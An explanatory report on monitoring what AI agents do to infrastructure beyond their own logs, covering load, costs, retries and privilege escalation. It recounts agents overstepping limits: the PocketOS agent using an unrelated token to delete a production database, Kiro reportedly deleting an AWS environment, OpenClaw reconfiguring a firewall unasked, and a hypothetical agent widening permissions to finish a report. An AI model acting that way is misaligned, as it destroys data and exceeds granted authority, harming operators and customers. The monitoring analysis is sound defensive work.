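# Monitoring the effects of AI agent actions on infrastructure beyond the agent's own logs

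## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and acting again. Companies let agents edit code, run commands, query databases and change cloud settings, so a request in plain English can lead to work on several machines the user has never heard of. The software that runs the agent keeps a log of the session. Monitoring an agent's effects on infrastructure means finding out what happened outside that log, such as which programs ran, which shared systems carried the load, who was billed and what changed. Most of the methods come from observability, the older engineering practice of judging a running system's condition from the data it produces. Agents make this harder because no programmer decided in advance which commands would run.

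### How an agent works

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that manages the prompts and tool calls passing between them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text, the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` and reporting the output. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

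The model produces only text. The tool-running software and the programs it starts carry out every action on a machine, and the model receives information about those actions only through the text that comes back. Bolin points out that an agent's real output is often the code it has written on the user's machine, with the closing message serving as a kind of confirmation. That message ends the turn even if something the agent started is still running elsewhere.

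### What the log holds

The agent's software keeps a log of prompts, model responses, tool calls and their results. Bolin prints a typical pair of entries. The first holds the model's request for a tool named `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and the directory to run it in. The second has the same call identifier and the text that the command printed. This is a nearly ideal record of reading a file, because the command's only purpose is to print that text. A command that deploys a new version of a website might also print a single line, and the log would then contain that line but not the deployment's effects on the website.

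Some systems log more than this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds reads and writes of the agent's stored memory, and the points at which it chose between courses of action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also include retrieved documents and messages between agents in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They found little reporting of tamper-protected logs, which is a weakness wherever an agent could falsify its own transcript. The running conversation is no substitute for a log. Codex, for example, replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length.

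Wang and colleagues call all this material "agent traces". Engineers usually use "trace" more narrowly, to mean the linked record of one request as it passes through several programs. Each step in a trace is called a span. A log is a series of dated entries, one for each event, and a metric is a number measured over time, such as requests per second.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export logs, metrics and traces to a company's monitoring system. Much of what it exports depends on the settings, according to Anthropic's reference page, *Monitoring*. When a tool finishes, the exported entry gives the tool's name, an identifier for the call, whether it succeeded, how long it took in milliseconds, and the size in bytes of the input and the result. The entry includes the text of the command only if someone turns on a further setting, and even then the software truncates any value over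 512 characters. By default, exported entries also leave out the text of prompts, and tracing is off. A company that collects only the default entries can therefore see that an agent ran a shell command for forty seconds and got sixty bytes back, but not which command it ran. The session transcript is stored in files separate from these exports.

Claude Code has metrics for lines of code changed, git commits and pull requests, but none for changes to a database or a cloud account. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has a similar gap. Its *Gen AI* list of field names covers a tool's name, arguments and result, but has no field for what the call did to another system. The result field applies only "if execution was successful", even though a script that stops with an error halfway through has already done half its work.

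*Agent System Operations* (2026) describes the metrics, logs and traces of agent systems as often unreliable, incomplete or "semantically insufficient". This seems fair for effects on infrastructure but a bit harsh on the logs, which are still the only records that show the instruction and the command together.

### One call, followed outward

An invented example shows how much two log entries can leave out. Staff at an online shop use an agent for small reporting jobs. On Monday morning, a manager asks it for the weekly revenue report. The shop keeps its data in a live orders database, which the website's checkout reads and writes, and in a data warehouse, a separate system for analysis. An outside company runs the warehouse and charges by the amount of data each query reads. An engineer wrote a script for this report last year, `weekly_revenue.py`, and the agent finds it in the shop's code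 repository.

The agent requests one tool call to run the script. The tool-running software starts a shell, which starts the script. The script starts a database client and the warehouse company's command-line tool. The client connects to the orders database and queries the past week's orders. The command-line tool logs in to the warehouse with a stored key and queries earlier weeks for comparison. After both return their figures, the script writes a spreadsheet, prints "Report saved" and stops, 41 seconds after it began. The software adds those two words to the prompt, and the agent tells the manager that her report is ready.

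The log now holds the command and the words "Report saved", but no separate entries for the two queries and the two logins. If the agent had written the script itself, the log would also hold the script's text from an earlier call, and a reader could work out which systems the script would contact. Even then, the log would not show how many rows the database read or whether anyone else had to wait during the read.

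Infrastructure state is the configuration, data, permissions and running resources of a system at a given moment. A side effect is a change or load that an agent's action causes but its task did not call for. The spreadsheet is a change of state but not a side effect, because the manager asked for it. A slower checkout would be a side effect, and so would a temporary table that the script left in the warehouse. Whether something counts as a side effect depends on the task, and people describe tasks loosely. Nobody asked the manager whether the agent could query the live database at nine on a Monday, and she might or might not have agreed.

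### Four blind spots

The most obvious gap is in recording programs that the agent starts indirectly. The tool-running software records the call it makes, but not what the called program goes on to start. Zheng and colleagues observe that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring at this level. The operating system does track which program started which. A program and all the programs it started, directly or indirectly, form a process tree. In the shop's case, the tree runs from the agent's software through the shell and the script to the database client and the warehouse tool. A script may produce its own telemetry, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so the script's data will not arrive in the same place as the agent's unless someone sets that up.

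Some effects of an agent's action occur after the log entry for it is complete. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a job to the file listing a computer's regular tasks. An hour later, the system's scheduler reads the file and runs the job. By then the agent may have exited, and the job is outside its process tree because the agent did not start the scheduler. Tools that log at the level of the agent's software, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, would record the request and the call that installed the job, but not the run. Bao and colleagues infer this from how the tools work and did not compare them on this case, though a test seems unlikely to show otherwise. The file still links the agent to the job, since the agent wrote it and the scheduler read it. A provenance graph can represent that link, unlike a process tree, because its edges show which programs,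 files and connections could have influenced which others.

An action can have delayed effects even without a scheduler, because some databases keep running a query after the program that sent it has stopped waiting. If the shop's script had also set up a nightly refresh of a warehouse table, the refresh would keep running and costing money every night after the manager had read her report.

An agent's log also leaves out the delays that its use of shared resources can cause other people. If an agent waits 41 seconds for a database query, its log records that wait, but not whether shoppers were delayed because their checkout pages needed the same database. Any such delay would appear in the measurements of the website and the database. The log can also understate how much a session costs. The cost figure that Claude Code exports is an estimate that the software increases after each request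 to the model, and it excludes other charges, such as a data warehouse provider's charge for reading three years of sales history.

The last gap occurs when an agent changes something in a system that another team or company runs. The agent gets back a short confirmation at best. The detailed record is in the other party's system, and that party decides how much to record, how long to keep it and who may read it. The shop can read its own agent's log at any time, but it relies on whatever history the warehouse company offers for a full list of everything done with its stored key in the warehouse system.

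### The records that other systems keep

Infrastructure records contain evidence for all four gaps. These are records made by any system other than the agent, from a database's query history to a bill. One common form is the audit log, in which a service records which identity performed which operation and when. Products vary widely, so the table describes the usual case.

| Record | What it shows | What it lacks | Who usually holds it |
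|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system events | Programs starting and stopping, the files they open and the connections they make, on one machine | The instruction behind them; work on other machines | Whoever runs the machine |
| Database query history | The text of each query, the database account, the start time and the duration | Which agent or session sent the query, if several programs use one account | Database administrators |
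| Cloud audit log | Which identity created, changed or deleted which cloud resource, and when | The task behind the request; often, reads and writes of individual files | The owner of the cloud account |
| Identity provider log | Logins, new access tokens, changes to group membership | What the holder of a token did with it afterwards | The security or IT team |
| Network log | Which address connected to which, when, and how many bytes passed | The content of encrypted traffic; usually the program behind the connection | The network team or cloud provider |
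| Service metrics | Response times, error rates, processor and memory use | Which caller caused a rise, since metrics are mostly totals | The team that runs the service |
| Billing export | Charges by service, account and period | Usually the single action behind a charge; figures come after the event | Finance, or the owner of the cloud account |

The cloud audit log looks like the most complete of these, but its default settings can leave out an agent's changes to stored data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its version CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail by default logs management events, which are operations on the set-up of an account, but not data events. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists reading, writing and deleting single files in storage, and changing single items in a database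 table, as examples of data events. With default settings, an agent could therefore delete ten thousand stored files without CloudTrail logging the deletions.

Timing causes smaller problems. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* states that entries reach the log about five minutes after the call on average, with no guarantee of that time and in no specific order. Anyone using the log to watch an agent live therefore sees its actions some minutes late. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes a built-in event history that covers management events from the last 90 days, so investigating older events requires a log that someone had already set up.

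Infrastructure records are also incomplete, because they show an operation without the reason for it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of Datadog report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs could capture an agent's final call without the prompt or document that led to it. When an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the receiving service may record that the engineer's token opened customer data, but not whether the engineer or the agent used it. Datadog sells monitoring software, but the point holds regardless, because a service that checks only a token has no other way to identify the caller. Zheng and colleagues make the more general point that existing tools capture either an agent's intent or its actions on the system, but not both.

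Correlation means matching agent logs with infrastructure records by a shared identifier, time, resource or content. Attribution goes further and identifies which agent, session and instruction caused an observed effect. In the invented shop, the agent log shows the script running from 9:02:10 to 9:02:51, and the orders database shows a long query that began at 9:02:14 under the `reporting` account. The times fit well, but a sales dashboard that refreshes every few minutes also uses that account, so the query may have come from the dashboard.

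## How agents slow shared services and run up costs

If the long query at 9:02 did come from the agent, its effect on shoppers would depend mostly on how busy the orders database already was. The database would absorb the extra work if it had plenty of spare capacity, but everyone would wait if it was close to its limit, and the agent's log would be the same in both cases.

### Why a busy service slows down so suddenly

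Queues form even when a service can keep up on average, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest model of a queue gives the mean response time, which is waiting plus processing, as

mean response time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

with both rates in requests per second. Take a database that can handle 100 requests a second. At 70 arrivals a second, the mean response time is 1/30 of a second, or about 33 milliseconds. If agents add 25 requests a second, the total is 95 and the mean becomes 1/5 of a second, or 200 milliseconds. Traffic has risen by about a third and the database is six times slower, for every user. At 99 arrivals a second, the mean would be a full second. A checkout page that makes ten database requests one after another would go from a third of a second to two seconds when the agents started work.

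An agent's log for this period contains only successful calls. Each took about 200 milliseconds, much less than the seconds a model often needs to produce its next response, so an engineer reading the log would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The formula applies when one server handles requests in the order they arrive and the queue can grow without limit. Requests must arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Processing times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The arrival rate must also stay below capacity, or the queue grows until the overload ends.

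Agents don't fit this model well. They can send requests in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. But an agent that makes one call at a time waits for each answer before it sends the next request, so it slows down along with the database and can't do much harm with small requests. The 25 extra requests a second would have to come from many agents working in parallel, or from a script that sends requests without waiting for answers.

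Large requests are a different matter. For a single server with any mix of processing times, a standard result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

mean wait = (arrival rate × mean of the squared processing time) / (2 × fraction of time the server is idle)

Because the formula squares the processing times, a few very long requests can dominate the result. In the earlier example, the server received 70 small requests a second, averaging 10 milliseconds of work each. If an agent adds one two-second query every ten seconds, the arrival rate rises only to 70.1 a second, too small a change to notice on a graph, but the mean wait rises from 23 milliseconds to about 2.1 seconds. Real databases usually work on many queries at once, so small requests can finish before large ones and the delays are shorter. If the server divided its time evenly among all the requests present, a 10-millisecond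 request would take about 100 milliseconds in this example.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured this effect in a service that converts text into lists of numbers for searching. Short search queries and long documents shared one queue. A short query took 5.6 milliseconds on average when no documents were coming in, 40 milliseconds when documents arrived at 106,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and 200 milliseconds at 128,000, so the final 21% increase in load made queries take five times as long. They also ran eight copies of a coding agent's software-installation task at once. The task took 54 seconds when each copy had its own 16 processors and 66 seconds when the eight copies shared all 128. Neither test involved a company database, but the same mechanism applies there.

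### Connections, locks and rate limits

A service can run out of database connections as well as processing power. Databases limit how many connections can be open at once, and the average number in use equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the average time each one holds its connection (Little's law). If the shop's website sends 200 requests a second and each holds a connection for a tenth of a second, it needs 20 connections on average. If an agent's heavy queries slow the database so that each request holds its connection for six tenths of a second, the website needs 120. A database with a limit of 100 would then start refusing shoppers' requests, even though the agent might hold only one connection.

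Agents may also hold connections open for long periods while idle. Chang and colleagues examined a day of production records from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. The agent's working environment stayed allocated throughout. The study did not count how many sessions had a database connection open. The risk comes from tools that keep a connection open for the whole session, since a command that connects, runs a query and exits frees its connection immediately.

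This kind of waiting does more damage when the agent holds a lock, which reserves a row or table during a change. An ordinary program changes a product's stock count and releases the lock within milliseconds. An agent might begin the change, then wait 40 seconds for the model to generate the next command. Every checkout that needs to update the same row waits too, but the agent's log contains just a normal update and a pause. Agents can block one another in the same way, as Zheng and colleagues found with file locks.

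Rate limits cap how many calls an account can make in a given period. Suppose the warehouse company allows the `reporting` account 100 queries a minute and the agent uses 95 of them. If the sales dashboard uses the same account and sends more than five queries in that minute, the extra ones are refused, and the refusals appear in the dashboard's log, not the agent's. Processing capacity can also be capped. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*, customers who pay by the query for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, generally get up to 2,000 "slots", or virtual processors, for all the queries in one project. An agent that runs several large queries can slow down other queries in the project, even on a system this large.

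### Retries

Programs commonly repeat a request that fails or takes too long. This is sensible when the fault is brief, but if the service is overloaded, each repeat makes the overload worse. Suppose 80 requests a second reach a database that can handle 100, and a slow spell causes 30% of them to time out and be sent once more. The database now receives 104 requests a second. Its queue grows, more requests time out, and the overload can outlast whatever caused the slow spell. If the database keeps running queries after the sender stops waiting, it will be working on two copies of the same query.

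Retries also multiply when one program calls another and both retry after errors. A warehouse tool might try a query three times before reporting an error. The script that calls the tool might run it three times, and the agent, after reading the error, might run the script three times. The warehouse could then receive up to 27 queries, while the agent's log records three calls.

Well-designed software waits longer after each failure and eventually stops. An agent reads the error message and decides what to do, so its behavior is much less predictable. It may wait, run the same command again, or rewrite the query slightly, and any system that checks for duplicates will treat the rewritten query as new. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports search sessions of up to 186 steps. Agents built on smaller models usually searched too little, but occasionally searched at great length or got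 stuck in long loops. The study recorded the agents' searches but not the load on the search system, so its warning about overburdened systems is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result.

### Sub-agents that repeat each other's work

An agent can start other agents, usually called sub-agents, and give each one part of the task or the whole task to attempt independently. Each sub-agent starts with its own prompt and can't use what the others have found unless it receives their results. Eight sub-agents investigating a fall in sales may therefore each list the tables, look up the column names and count last week's orders.

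In *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much of this work overlaps. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, make 50 independent attempts at each problem in BIRD, a collection of questions that require database queries. They then broke every query into the operations the database would carry out, such as scanning a table or joining two tables. Often less than 10–20% of the work was distinct, and the rest was duplicated. Fifty attempts at the same question are bound to overlap, so this is closer to a worst case than to what happens when a coordinating agent divides the work well.

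In their second experiment, they studied agents working alone. They collected 44 traces of OpenAI's o3 model attempting 22 tasks twice each, with data spread over two different databases, and labelled every action by hand. The agent sent an average of 12.67 queries per attempt. About seven explored tables and columns, four tried part of the answer, and only 1.26 tried the whole answer. Adding hints to the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information, cut the average to 10.38. So most of the load came from the agent exploring the data, which a person who already knew the data would mostly skip.

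In the BIRD tests, extra requests raised the success rate by 14–70%. The agent's operator gets the better answers while the database's owner handles the extra load, so the operator has little reason to send fewer queries.

Liu and colleagues also report that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate working copies of a database) as humans did, and undid changes 50 times as often. They give no method for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how reliable it is.

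A cache, which stores recent results for reuse, should prevent some of the repeated work. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) argues that ordinary caches match the exact text of a query, so they miss queries that ask for the same thing in different words. It offers no measurements, but exact repeats, which ordinary caches can catch, are common in web search. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 queries from a search agent in production and found that 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, accounting for 67.3% of all calls. Many of the repeats probably came from different users asking about the same things, rather than from sub-agents. In a trial, caching removed 35.2% of the redundant calls and reduced total search time by 19.3%.

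Newer models may make fewer tool calls without sending fewer queries. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 typically solved a problem with one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed five programs to explore a database that GPT-5.5 explored with one. The paper recommends the single program because it costs less, but this approach can make the agent harder to monitor, since one tool call in the log may cover many queries.

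### Changes that spread

An agent can also cause a slowdown or outage by changing something that other services depend on. Suppose that on Monday the shop's agent notices the `reporting` password written in plain text in a script and replaces it with a new one. The database accepts the change, and the sales dashboard keeps working because its connection is already open. When the dashboard restarts on Thursday, it tries the old password, fails, and retries every few seconds until the database locks the account. The weekly revenue script, which uses the same account, then fails too. The agent's log shows only that Monday's password change succeeded.

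Large outages have followed this pattern without any agent. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro describes three from 2025, including one at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. A permissions change there caused a database query to return duplicate results, which another system turned into an oversized configuration file. The program that handled web traffic rejected the file. Vaccaro also gives a hypothetical example in which three agents bring down a database within two minutes as one adds capacity, another removes it to save money and a third redirects traffic. Cisco has a commercial interest in infrastructure monitoring, and the Cloudflare failure is better evidence that a valid change in one place can stop a service elsewhere because it actually happened.

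Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, demonstrate a similar case in a laboratory. OpenClaw is an agent that people operate through chat messages, with extensive control over the computer it runs on. When a user asked for a basic security check, the agent went on to change the firewall and restart services without confirmation, and the machine became inaccessible. Each step seemed justifiable given the one before. One demonstration is not enough to estimate how often agents go wrong in this way.

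### Paying for the data a query reads

Some services charge for an agent's extra work. BigQuery stores each column of a table separately and, under its default pricing, charges for all the data in the columns a query selects, regardless of the size of the result. Google Cloud warns that adding `LIMIT`, which caps the number of rows returned, does not reduce the charge. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gives the list price as $6.25 per tebibyte (TiB), or about 1.1 terabytes.

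Suppose the shop grows, and a manager asks an agent why sales fell. The agent starts eight sub-agents. Each sub-agent runs 30 queries on a table of customer activity, and each query reads 2 terabytes but returns a dozen rows.

8 sub-agents × 30 queries × 2 TB = 480 TB, or about 437 TiB

437 TiB × $6.25 = about $2,730

The agents' logs show 240 successful calls, each returning perhaps a few hundred bytes. If the company collects only the size of each result, as in Claude Code's default export, the calls look like some of the smallest jobs of the day.

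Small differences in the set-up can greatly change the total. BigQuery does not charge for results from its cache, so if all eight sub-agents sent the same 30 queries and the cache answered the repeats, the cost would fall to about $340. If the table held three years of data divided by date, and each query asked only for the past week, the cost would be about $17. Failed queries are free, so retries after an error may only add delay. Cancelling a query partway through may save nothing, because Google Cloud can still charge up to the full price for it.

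Customers can instead pay for processing capacity over time. With a fixed amount of capacity, the 240 queries would add nothing to the bill but would compete with everyone else's queries. If capacity grows automatically with demand, the bill rises too.

The charge usually becomes visible hours after the queries run. The warehouse counts the data as each query runs, but a billing system typically gathers these counts in batches and applies prices, discounts and free allowances before it publishes a total. By then the sub-agents have finished, so it is too late to stop them.

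The bill also tends to show who pays rather than which program ran the queries. Google Cloud charges all of a BigQuery project's queries to the project's billing account, so the finance team may see only that the cost of analysis rose by $2,730 on Monday. The query history shows the login and the amount of data for each query, but if the agents, the weekly script and the dashboard all log in as `reporting`, it lists them all under that name. The history is still better for early warning, because multiplying the data read by the price gives an estimate before the bill arrives. BigQuery also lets customers cap the cost of a single query and set limits for a user or project.

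### What agents spent in a test warehouse

Tomitsuka and colleagues, at the company TextQL, measured these costs across 14 models. They simulated a food delivery business in New York and put its records into a BigQuery warehouse with 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows. Agents had to complete 210 tasks, such as forecasting courier pay or finding fraudulent accounts. Over 9,869 runs, they read 986 TiB of data, equivalent to reading the entire warehouse more than 1,100 times. At list price, those reads cost $6,160, compared with $14,502 for the models.

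The table gives the results for six of the models. A task counts as solved if the agent scored at least 95 out of 100.

| Model | Warehouse cost per task | Warehouse share of total cost | Warehouse cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.61 | 18% | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.82 | 15% | $2.37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.31 | 76% | $7.42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.65 | 92% | $8.47 |
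| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.63 | 25% | $11.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.25 | 56% | $17.55 |

The model's price was a poor guide to the total cost of using it. GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.06 per task in model fees but $0.70 with warehouse costs included, so a company that tracked only model spending would have missed over 90% of the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest warehouse cost per task but the highest warehouse cost per solved task, because 84% of its warehouse spending went on tasks where it scored below 5.

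A few expensive runs also pulled the averages up. The median Muse Spark task cost $0.68 in warehouse charges, but one run cost $11.36. No query could read more than 20 GiB, but this didn't cap the total cost because the researchers set no limit on the number of queries. The $11.36 run would have needed at least 90.

These are estimates based on the amount of data read, not invoices, and real companies' data and tasks will differ. The test warehouse held only 941 gigabytes, so no agent could have run a 2-terabyte query like those in the invented example. The average run cost about 62 cents. A bill of $2,730 requires much larger tables and no effective cap, and the experiment can't show how often companies have tables that large without an effective cap.

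### Reported outages

Evidence from real outages is much thinner. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, and the count depends heavily on what the company accepts as a case. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agent sessions that went well.

GitHub's *An update on GitHub availability* (2026) is more useful, because GitHub runs the service it describes, a site where developers store and share code. Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, writes that agents' development work has grown sharply since late December 2025. He says the change in how people build software is the main reason GitHub now plans for 30 times its present scale, up from 10 times. He also describes how queues deepen and retries add traffic under heavy load. But he doesn't say how much of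 the traffic comes from agents, or blame them for either of the two recent incidents he discusses. One was a fault in how GitHub combined code changes. In the other, a search system was overloaded, probably by a botnet attack.

The best-known outage attributed to an agent happened at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. It reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Reuters repeated this account in a story carried by WIXX and reported that an Amazon spokesperson had confirmed that an interruption occurred.

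Amazon published a reply disputing the newspaper's explanation and attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

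The two accounts are partly compatible. Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. A misconfigured role would explain why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper's sources describe how it happened. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give a duration to compare with the reported 13 hours. Its reply also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company refers to "both instances" and says the other one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

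Kiro's session log and the account's audit log should show which command ran and under which role. Amazon would have both logs, and it has the internal review that the Financial Times mentions. For now, the outage and an agent's involvement in it are confirmed, but the cause is disputed. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them.

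## How agents end up with more access than their task needs

An agent that runs with its user's permissions, as Amazon employees described, usually starts with far more access than its task needs. An engineer may be able to delete every database her company owns, though she might need to delete one only once a year. If she asks an agent running with her permissions to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, the agent can also delete the databases.

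In security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond the intended ones. An agent can do this with ordinary commands while trying to finish a legitimate job, although the term is usually associated with attackers exploiting software flaws.

### Four routes to extra access

The first way an agent gets more access than it needs is by inheriting its user's access, as in the engineer's case. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases for software developers, applies a person's project access to everything that person signs in to, including its command-line tool and its own agent. If a person has several roles on the same project, the highest one applies. These rules are sensible for people, but they give an agent signed in as an administrator the administrator's full access. Some services let users share less. For example, a user who connects an outside application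 to Railway can choose which projects it may reach. Another remedy is to give agents separate identities.

An agent can also find a credential that someone created for another purpose. Many services accept a token, a string of characters, in place of a login, so anyone who can read an old settings file can use the token in it. Coding agents read a lot of files, especially when debugging.

Tokens often give more access than their purpose requires, partly because a broad token is less trouble. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a thread on Railway's forum, the user jjao couldn't get a token for a single workspace (a group of projects) to work. Someone replied that the job needed an account token, which covers everything its owner can reach, and switching to one solved the problem.

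The third way is through roles, which a person or program can take on temporarily. Some roles allow their holder to take on other roles. An agent that starts with permission to publish web pages might switch to a second role and then a third, and end up able to change a database. The rules that allow these switches were each written deliberately, often years apart and for different reasons.

Finally, an agent may change the permissions themselves. Suppose the shop's weekly report fails because the `reporting` account can't read the table of refunds. The agent is running with an engineer's administrator rights, so it gives `reporting` access to every table and runs the script again. The report arrives on time, but the new permission stays in place after the session ends. Anyone who knows the `reporting` password can now read the refunds and every other table in the database.

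### The confused deputy

Engineers often describe these problems with the term "confused deputy", which comes from a short 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

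The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The customer didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for other people. It was confused because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use authority they don't have themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that combines a reference to a file with permission to use it. If customers had been required to supply a capability for the output file, they could not have chosen the billing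 records, because they had no capability for them.

Whether an agent is a confused deputy depends on who is asking, so the term doesn't match any one of the four routes. If an engineer asks an agent to do something she is allowed to do herself, the agent isn't a confused deputy, even if it makes mistakes. If it uses her rights to follow an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, it is in the same position as the compiler. The same is true if a junior colleague asks a shared agent for salary data that only the agent's token can open, or if the agent switches roles or edits permissions to satisfy that request.

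An agent can also be the customer. If it is allowed to edit a script but not to access the live database, and a deployment system runs the script with full database rights, the deployment system is the deputy. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe a version with two agents, in which an attacker gets one agent to carry out privileged operations on behalf of the other. They compiled their list of 193 threats using generative AI and an expert's review, so it covers what could happen but not how often it does.

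### Access as a graph

A list of permissions usually shows what each identity can do directly. To find out what an identity can do in several steps, engineers draw the permissions as a graph. The points are identities, roles and resources, and an arrow from one point to another means the first can use, take on or change the second. An identity can reach a resource if a chain of arrows leads from the identity to the resource.

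Suppose the shop creates an identity called `report-agent` for its reporting work. Three grants matter here.

| Grant | Why someone made it | What the record of its use shows |
|---|---|---|
| `report-agent` may take on the role `publisher` | Finished reports go on an internal web page | A permitted role change by `report-agent` |
| `publisher` may take on the role `db-maintenance` | New versions of the website sometimes need a new database column | A permitted role change by `publisher` |
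| `db-maintenance` may change the orders database | Administrators use it for repairs | A permitted change by `db-maintenance` |

Together they form a chain:

report-agent → publisher → db-maintenance → orders database

The reporting agent can change customers' orders, although nobody decided that it should be able to. A manager wouldn't discover this by looking up the agent's permissions, which show that it can publish web pages, or by looking up access to the orders database, where only the maintenance role is listed.

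A computer can find the chain by following arrows outward from the agent, or with matrix multiplication. Let A be a table with a row and a column for each point, containing 1 where an arrow leads from the row's point to the column's point and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying A by itself gives the number of two-step chains between each pair of points, and multiplying by A again gives the number of three-step chains. In this example, the entries for `report-agent` and the orders database are

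A: 0  A²: 0  A³: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

so the agent can reach the database, but only in three steps.

Each step looks authorised in its own record because an authorisation check normally covers only whether an identity may perform a given operation on a given resource. It doesn't take into account the task the identity is working on, because the system doesn't have that information. The three checks in the example all correctly return "yes". The name in the record also changes between steps, so a search for `report-agent` in the database's history finds nothing. Asking a person to approve each step helps only if the request is clear. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the underlying operation is a direct change to a live production database.

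Access graphs can overstate the danger by including chains that nobody could follow. This happens when a graph ignores conditions on role changes, some of which work only from the office network or with a second person's approval. Graphs can also miss chains. Anyone who can read a file containing a token can reach everything the token opens, but the file's permissions don't show that it contains one, so someone has to scan the files for tokens and add the arrows to the graph.

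When permissions are fixed, finding every resource an agent can reach is easy, even in a large company. It is harder when the agent can change permissions, because it can grant new access. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that if the rules for changing permissions are general enough, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an identity could eventually gain a particular right. In practice, it is sensible to treat an agent that can edit a system's permissions as if it already had all of them.

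### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's production database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS founder Jer Crane published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

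The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. PocketOS kept its volumes at Railway, so the agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.

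The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. This deleted the production database stored on the volume, along with its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

As a graph, this is another chain of three arrows: the agent could read the file, the file contained the token, and the token gave permission to delete the volume. Crane says he didn't know the token gave that permission and would never have stored it if he had.

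On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

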